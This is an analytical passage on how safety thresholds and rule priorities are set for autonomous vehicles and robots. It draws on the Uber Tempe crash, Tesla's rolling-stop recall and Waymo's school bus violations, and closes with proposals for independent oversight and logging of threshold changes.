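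Under this proposal, the vehicle ranks efficiency below safety, but regulators weigh the two against each other when they set the numbers. The argument is strong because nobody can avoid this trade-off. A town that chooses a speed limit of 30 km/h over one of 10 has already made it, and people can at least challenge a published number. The proposal does need regulators with enough expertise to question companies' figures. Its guarantee covers only accidents that the vehicle causes, so a crash that the vehicle could have prevented but didn't cause would not count against its driving policy.

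### Koopman's case for several separate limits

In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the safety researcher Koopman argues that a vehicle should be judged by whether it avoids every crash it reasonably can, rather than by whether it is to blame. Koopman also denies that fewer deaths overall are enough. In one thought experiment, every car in the United States becomes autonomous and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000. But all the victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, hit by cars that were speeding and had just run a red light. Koopman doubts that anybody would accept this as a success.

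A second example concerns who bears the risk. If robotaxi passengers never died but pedestrian deaths tripled from the 2022 figure of 7,522, the total would be about 22,600, far below 40,000, but people who could not afford a robotaxi would be in much greater danger.

Both outcomes would be acceptable under a single weighted measure. A company that had found a way to save one passenger could also ignore red lights until the added harm cancelled out that benefit. Koopman instead proposes a separate threshold for each concern. Among other things, vehicles should cause no more harm overall than human drivers, should not shift substantial risk onto any group, and should obey road rules unless the circumstances justify an exception. A vehicle that fails one threshold is unacceptable however well it does on the others. Once it passes them all, nobody should hold it back for being imperfect.

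This gives safety and law equal rank, with neither able to compensate for the other, and lets the company pursue efficiency within the thresholds. The fleet could then run close to every threshold, as the warehouse planner does with its risk limit. The exception for justified rule-breaking also brings back the need for judgement, because a company has to decide in advance which circumstances justify breaking a rule.

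The most serious objection is that, in the first thought experiment, keeping the cars off the road would lead to 30,000 more deaths a year. Koopman expects acceptance to begin with vehicles that meet the other thresholds, even if they save somewhat fewer lives. That is a good answer if engineers can fix the red-light running in a few months, but a much weaker one if the fix takes ten years.

Koopman and Mobileye agree that a vehicle should obey its limits while driving and not trade them off against other goals, but they would count failures differently. Koopman lists a robotaxi driving past a stopped school bus as a safety incident, even if no accident results.

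### Uber's delay before braking

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the vehicle's data to reconstruct what its software did.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software concluded or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Detected her as a vehicle outside its path |
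| 5.2 | 44.6 | Classified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.7–44.8 | Switched between "vehicle" and "unknown" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Classified her as a stationary bicycle |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Saw an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Saw a bicycle in its path and suppressed emergency braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Began to slow gradually and sounded an alert |

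Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it ignored its record of how she had been moving. So it treated her as stationary or as travelling along the next lane until she was in front of the car. This failure of perception and prediction lasted more than four seconds.

Several thresholds then made things worse. The software defined an emergency as needing to brake harder than 7 m/s² or to increase braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, without alerting the operator when that second began. It then braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision, and otherwise slowed gradually.

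By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car would have hit her at about 18 mph instead of 39 if it had braked at 7 m/s² from the start of that second. If its deceleration had increased at no more than 5 m/s³, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. The one-second delay therefore did less harm by itself than the earlier failure to recognise a person crossing the road.

The software's failure to brake hard when a collision was unavoidable was also a fault in how it scored collisions. It counted hitting someone at 20 mph as no better than hitting them at 39 mph, like the yes-or-no collision rule at the top of a rulebook, so the car's behavior depended on a lower-priority objective, smooth driving. Uber changed this after the crash, and the software now brakes as hard as its limits allow to make an impact less severe.

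Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres. Needless hard braking is uncomfortable but can also cause a rear-end collision, so this explanation is partly about safety. Streetsblog (2018) gathered press accounts that cited passenger comfort and a rush to meet an internal goal. Two anonymous sources also said that Uber had made its emergency braking less sensitive to unidentified objects. These accounts may be right, but they come from journalists and unnamed employees, and the NTSB's account of the delay relies on the reason Uber gave.

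The NTSB found that Uber had removed the second operator from its test vehicles, which gave the remaining one more to do and took away a safeguard. The company could check recordings of its operators but rarely did. The operator in the Tempe crash was streaming a television show on a phone. The NTSB concluded that an inadequate safety culture had contributed to the crash.

### Tesla's rolling stop

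Tesla's 2022 recall concerned how its cars were designed to behave at all-way stops, not a failure of perception. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which contains Tesla's own account, describes a feature that let cars pass through these junctions at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. It worked only if the driver had switched it on, visibility was good, every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and no relevant cars, cyclists or pedestrians were nearby. If any condition was not met, the car stopped completely.

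Tesla released the feature in October 2020. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, it agreed to disable the feature in 53,822 vehicles. It knew of no crashes or injuries.

This was a product decision that ranked the law too low. The conditions amount to a safety threshold, and once the car met it, making progress took priority over the duty to stop. Tesla's filing gives no motive. The company may have wanted to save time or to imitate human drivers, many of whom roll through empty junctions, but that is only an inference.

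Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). The lack of known crashes is consistent with that, but Tesla accepts in its own filing that the feature may increase the risk of a collision. Musk's reply also doesn't address the legal breach. Koopman's exception for extenuating circumstances would hardly cover saving a few seconds at a junction.

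The problem continued even after the feature was disabled. In February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles because the same driving software could behave unsafely at junctions and didn't always follow speed limits. According to Fortune (2023), the notice's examples again included failing to stop completely.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's recall in December 2025 is the clearest example of a wrong priority order. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Waymo's robotaxis had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, classified themselves as blocking it, and drove on while its red lights were still flashing.

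The feature was older than the release but had not caused this behaviour before. The wrong ranking was presumably already in the software and did no harm until the new predictions brought the two rules into conflict. The remedy changed the ranking so that clearing the way no longer takes priority over staying stopped.

Efficiency was only an indirect factor, because the cars broke the law to let other vehicles through, and nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the company wanted faster trips. The fault affected 3,067 vehicles and led to 12 citations but no collisions.

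A later incident had a different cause. At 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The veto had kept the car stopped until the assistant lifted it by mistake. Allowing one remote answer to lift the veto is a product decision, although the NTSB was still investigating the cause when it published this account in March.

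Waymo vehicles committed enough school bus safety violations that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing the street. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy.

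Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, 2026). Its chief safety officer has also said that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026). That is quite possible, given that five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. But Texas law requires every driver to stop, so stopping more often than human drivers do would not excuse the times a Waymo car fails to stop.

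Another Waymo case closely resembles Mobileye's residential street example. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation, noting that it was drop-off time and that other children and a crossing guard were nearby. A program can check whether the car was within the speed limit, but it takes judgement to decide whether the car was going too fast for that street at that hour, and how close to the car to assume a child might appear.

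### Limits under cost pressure

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed an influential explanation of how organisations approach danger. He pictured everyday work as moving within three boundaries, beyond which lie business failure, an intolerable workload and accidents. Managers cut costs to stay in business, and staff find easier ways to do the job to keep their workload tolerable. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the accident boundary.

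People notice costs and effort every day, but they rarely notice that an accident has become more likely, especially when safeguards overlap, because removing one has no visible effect as long as the others hold.

In the warehouse, the risk limit can more than double before a collision gives any warning. At 200 deliveries a day and a risk of 10 collisions per million deliveries, a collision is expected about once every 500 days. Suppose the managers raise the limit by a fifth after each month without a collision, and the planner always uses all of it. There is a 64% chance that five months will pass without a collision, and by then the limit is about 25 per million. Each increase looks reasonable after a month without a collision, but such a month is almost as likely at a risk of 25 per million as at 10.

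Among the vehicle cases, Uber's fits this account best. The company removed the second operator and seldom checked the one who remained, and neither decision did obvious harm until the night of the crash. But the NTSB's findings don't establish that cost pressure led to either decision. The Tesla and Waymo cases didn't involve gradual drift. Tesla deliberately introduced the rolling stop in a single release, and Waymo's fault followed a change to its prediction software.

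One objection to Rasmussen's model is that drift is much easier to recognise after an accident. Investigators can then present almost any series of cost savings as a path towards the accident, even though similar savings at other companies did not end in one. Rasmussen also doesn't specify where the boundary is or how fast an organisation will approach it, so the model is hard to test.

Research on high-reliability organisations is evidence that drift isn't inevitable. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people worked under heavy pressure for years with few serious accidents. Rasmussen's model allows for such cases because it includes safety efforts that counteract drift, but it doesn't predict when those efforts will succeed.

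Allowing a robot to operate closer to a limit is sometimes justified. If better sensors show that it stops sooner than its designers assumed, letting it move closer to people may not reduce the real safety margin. A raised threshold is therefore a reason to ask for the evidence, not proof that anyone has put speed ahead of safety.

### Control over the thresholds

The person who sets a safety threshold should not also have a throughput target. Operations managers can explain how a limit affects their work and ask for a change, but someone else should decide. Tesla kept its rolling stop in use for 15 months and ended it only after meetings with an outside regulator. Waymo's Field Safety Committee and Safety Board ordered its software fix and its recall, so internal bodies can act, although both belong to the company whose cars they judge.

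Outside bodies can also review limits before a robot goes into service. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to apply for permission to test. Each application would include a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators, and experts would evaluate it. For industrial robots, much of this review happens while the standard is being written. ISO invited trade unions and safety regulators, along with manufacturers and employers, to help draft Part 1.

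An independent owner who never hears about late deliveries can instead make a limit needlessly strict. Staff may then find ways round it, just as pilots would have switched off a ground-avoidance system that interrupted them too often. The owner should therefore see how much the limit reduces efficiency, but should not be rewarded for improving efficiency.

Every change to a threshold should be logged with the old and new values, the reason, the evidence and the approver's name. In the warehouse, five consecutive 20% increases would be obvious on one page, even though each seemed minor at the time. The log should also show which approvals relied on new safety evidence and which relied only on the absence of accidents.

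A log of thresholds would not have caught Waymo's fault, because the company changed its prediction software and left the older feature alone. Engineers also need to run every new release through a fixed set of situations, including a stopped school bus, and record any change in what the robot does. If the robot drives past the bus, the release should fail even if no threshold has changed.

Incidents should trigger a review even when nobody is hurt, since collisions are too rare to give early warning. Waymo partly did this after its monitoring picked up the first known event on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. The company decided on a fix 38 days later and finished installing it on 17 November, 56 days after the event. All 12 citations date from that period. NHTSA started its own investigation in October because of media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo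 AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

A faster response is to tighten the limit first and investigate afterwards. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, after five more incidents in November. Such a pause means fewer trips, but it can start before engineers have correctly identified the cause. Loosening a limit can wait for a full review.

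The review also has to continue after the fix, with somebody checking whether the behaviour has stopped. The five incidents the district reported came after Waymo said it had updated the software. Almost a year later, NHTSA opened its inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate.
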